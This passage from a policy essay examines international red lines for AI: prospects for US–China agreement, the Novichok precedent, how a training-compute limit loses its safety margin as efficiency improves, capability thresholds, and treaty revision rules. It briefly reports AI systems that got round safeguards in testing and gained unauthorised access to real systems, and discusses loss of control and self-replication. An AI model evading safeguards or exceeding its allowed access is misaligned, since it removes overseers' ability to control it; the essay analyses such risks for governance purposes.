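Proponents can reply that agreement is easier when there are few leading countries and companies. Guterres said in Barbados that two countries and a limited number of companies hold most of the capacity to turn AI into a weapon. The superpowers' 1990 chemical weapons deal shows how much two governments can settle before a wider negotiation ends. But having few veto players helps less if they disagree widely, as the two leading countries may on AI.

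A better reply from proponents is that a dangerous AI system may threaten the country that builds it. A government might want a biological weapon, hoping to use it only against enemies, but few would want an AI system that escapes their control or helps terrorists make a pathogen. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, although they compete in almost every other part of AI. In September 2026, concern about catastrophic risk put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting of Presidents Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

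This common interest probably covers some red lines better than others. As powerful models become cheaper, both countries should want stricter rules on those that could help terrorists, because many more people could get them. They have less reason to limit AI hacking tools or autonomous weapons, which their own armed forces want. For loss of control, the difficulty is mostly what each government believes. A government that thinks the risk is small, or that its rival will ignore it, may continue development even though it would regret the result.

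### Would an incident change their minds?

A serious accident or attack could bring governments closer together, and the Chemical Weapons Convention offers an encouraging precedent. In March 2018 someone used a Novichok nerve agent to poison a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. The United Kingdom blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Yet in November 2019 the treaty's members agreed by consensus to add Novichok agents to the list of chemicals under the strictest controls, the first change to the list since the treaty took effect in 1997. Russia joined the consensus after putting forward its own proposal.

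AI has already had some smaller incidents, which have so far led to statements and voluntary promises. The leaders who signed the September 2026 statement mentioned AI systems that had got round safeguards during testing and gained unauthorised access to real systems. These incidents helped persuade 20 governments to sign, but the United States and China did not join them. At the end of that month, AI executives signed a "morally binding" accord to police themselves after a meeting at the White House (Euronews, *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting*, 2026).

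A worse incident might produce more change, but red line campaigners can't easily rely on this argument, because they want rules in advance of harm they think could be irreversible. An incident small enough to recover from might also be too small to change a leading state's policy. The Novichok decision required relatively little of states, since a country that respected the treaty had no such weapons to give up.

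### A worked example with a computing limit

The claim that AI changes faster than treaties is easiest to test with a numerical red line. Developers train a model by running an enormous number of calculations on computer chips to adjust it, and they count these calculations in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Several proposals use this total because more calculations usually produce a more capable model, and the total is easier to measure than a capability such as skill at deception. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives 10²⁶ operations as the size of the largest training run to date. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such figures, estimated that the company xAI had used about five times as many for a model it released in July 2025.

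Suppose states ban training runs above 10²⁶ operations because experts think training a model able to help a novice make a biological weapon would take 10²⁷. The limit therefore has a tenfold safety margin when the states sign the treaty.

Better methods then reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. In 2024, researchers mostly from Epoch AI estimated that this requirement had halved about every eight months for language models. If the trend continued, the treaty's safety margin would change as follows.

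| Years after signing | Operations needed for the dangerous capability | Limit that would keep the tenfold margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 3.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 4.4 × 10²⁵ | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 5 | 5.5 × 10²⁴ | 5.5 × 10²³ |

The margin would disappear after about 27 months, and a company could then train the dangerous model without breaking the treaty. The cluster munitions treaty took 26 months from adoption to entry into force, so an AI treaty that took as long would have almost no margin left on the day it took effect. By the first five-yearly review conference, a lawful training run could be 18 times larger than the dangerous model required.

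These figures are rough. The researchers' range for the halving time was about 5 to 14 months, so the margin would last between 17 months and nearly four years. They measured how well models predict text, and skill in biology may improve at a different rate. Some improvements work only in very large training runs, so banning such runs might slow progress below the limit. On the other hand, the total leaves out the computation a finished model does while working on a problem, and developers have improved their models a good deal by letting them reason for longer.

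Updating the limit would restore the margin but also make the treaty harder to enforce. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips one month at 40% of their rated speed. A site of that size uses well over 100 megawatts of electricity and is hard to hide. After five years, inspectors would have to look for runs on about 550 such chips, which could fit in an ordinary server room. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders can verify and audit limits on frontier development. That seems plausible for the largest sites, but less so as the necessary equipment shrinks.

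A fixed threshold can also become too broad. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above that threshold by June 2025. The Act gives their developers extra duties but does not ban the models. An international ban at the same level would have outlawed many ordinary commercial products within about a year.

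### Limits based on what a model can do

States could avoid the problem of efficiency by defining the red line in terms of the capability itself. Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic already do something similar. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* explains that they have published thresholds at which they would consider the risk from a model unacceptable. A company can quickly tighten or loosen its threshold.

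A capability threshold could go out of date, though not by becoming easier to meet as chips or methods improved. One of the campaign's examples would prohibit the uncontrolled release of AI agents that can carry out every stage of an attack on "hardened critical infrastructure". Developers might comply by releasing several agents that each perform one stage, and leave users to combine them. Engineers would also have to test for the capability, and a test that was hard when diplomats wrote it into an annex might be of little use three years later.

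The models might also cross the line before the treaty took effect. States would then have to withdraw products that people were already using, or raise the threshold. The ban on blinding lasers was easier because armies had barely begun to buy the weapons. The campaign's organisers cite a forecast, from a 2024 Google DeepMind evaluation, that AI might be able to copy itself and spread across the internet as early as late 2025, with a median estimate of 2027. On that forecast, a treaty banning self-replication would have had very little time to take effect.

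Some of the proposed lines move with the technology. Another of the campaign's examples covers AI that finds and exploits unknown software flaws faster than defenders can repair them. If defenders improve, the line moves without a treaty amendment. But a developer cannot know in advance whether a model will cross it, and governments would dispute the evidence.

### What a frozen red line would still do

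Some prohibitions do not depend on the state of the technology. A rule that only a human may order a nuclear launch would mean much the same in 2040 as in 2026, as would a ban on using AI to produce images of child sexual abuse. The BWC's ban, which depends on purpose, has aged well for the same reason. The fourth step of the warning is therefore too general. It applies strongly to limits that use numbers or tests, but weakly to bans on a particular use.

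General bans last longer than precise rules, which soon need revising, but they are harder to check, as the BWC also shows. If the text does not specify what inspectors may measure, a government can agree to it and still hide a violation. Negotiators could combine the two approaches by putting a broad ban in the treaty and numbers in an annex that is easier to change.

Individual countries can go further than a treaty. The European Union prohibits several uses of AI, and the campaign group ControlAI wants national regulators to ban dangerous capabilities and license models above certain computing thresholds. National rules can also apply to foreign companies that want customers there. President Macron has argued that accepting the principles of the Paris declaration should be a condition of market access. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants buyers to have the right to cut off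 a model in an emergency, as "a condition of the sale".

This would help most with products that companies sell. If a company used a model only inside its laboratory, or an army developed one in secret, neither would need a foreign regulator's permission. If such a model escaped control or helped someone make a pathogen, the harm could still cross borders. The campaign's organisers want an international treaty partly because companies could otherwise move to the country with the weakest rules.

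A weak treaty could also hinder better national laws, because companies opposing a new domestic rule could say they already met the international standard. This happens in other fields too, and it is a reason to state clearly in the treaty that its limits are a minimum.

### Rules for changing the terms

The campaign's organisers say a future treaty should have a clear list of prohibitions, a way to verify compliance, and an independent body to oversee it. They do not mention a rule for revising the list. The September statement proposes an institution that would convene states when AI crosses a threshold. This would make sure that governments met in time, but if they then had to decide by consensus, any one of them could still block action.

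**Voting with a right to opt out.** Members could tighten a limit by a large majority, and any member that objected within a fixed time would be exempt from the change. The International Whaling Commission works this way. In 1982 its members voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to stop commercial whaling. Norway objected and still hunts whales. Japan objected too, withdrew its objection under American pressure, and left the commission in 2019 to resume commercial hunting.

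Under such a rule, no state can stop the others, and a state that opts out has to do so openly. But the countries most likely to opt out are those whose participation matters most. If the United States rejected a lower computing limit, China would probably reject it too. Under the Montreal Protocol, a state can opt out of an adjustment only by leaving the treaty, but the leading AI states would be much less likely to accept that condition in advance.

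A treaty could contain the prohibition itself and leave the numbers and tests to **technical annexes that an expert body can change**. The EU's AI Act works similarly, since the European Commission can change its computing threshold unless the Parliament or the member governments object. A draft treaty from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, would do something similar internationally. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and let a technical body change that limit.

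Letting an expert body set the limit is the fastest of the methods. In the worked example, the limit has to fall by about 65% a year to keep its margin, which experts could manage with one decision every few months. But a change of that size would decide which companies could build their next model, so governments would fight over who sat on the body and would probably demand a right to overrule it. The Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure is a compromise of this kind. A change to its list takes effect if the executive council recommends it and no member objects within 90 days. If a member objects, the full conference decides, if necessary by a two-thirds vote. Even with this rule, the Novichok agents were not added to the list until June 2020, 27 months after the attack, which is as long as the safety margin would last in the example.

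A treaty that expired after three years unless renewed would force its members to reconsider its terms. It would also help states that want stricter terms, if the holdouts valued the treaty enough to make concessions. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years. When its members met in 1995 to decide on an extension, countries without nuclear weapons used the occasion to get promises from the nuclear-armed members, including one to finish negotiating the test ban by the next year.

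A holdout can use the deadline too, by demanding weaker terms in exchange for renewal, as state A could in the five-state example. The treaty might also end. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

Negotiators could reduce this risk by writing terms that tighten automatically. For example, the computing limit could fall by half each year unless two-thirds of the members voted to stop the cut. A state that wanted looser terms would then need allies, because it could not block the cut just by refusing to agree. This would reverse the default that protects the BWC's founding terms. However, the schedule could prove too strict if progress slowed, and governments that foresaw this might never sign.

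The countries that signed the September statement or the Paris declaration could start with a short treaty of their own, with voting rules that the whole UN would never accept. According to Macron, 18 heads of state or government had signed the declaration by 23 November. The signatories include Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom, which together have large markets and some important AI companies. These countries could agree to buy only from developers that accept outside testing, which might influence American firms more than a treaty that Washington refused to sign.

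But unless the United States or China joined, the treaty would not directly cover most of the leading developers. Members could also lose investment to countries with looser rules, and might then hesitate to tighten their own. Unlike the landmine ban, a ban on uncontrollable AI would give its members little protection if a company elsewhere could still build it.
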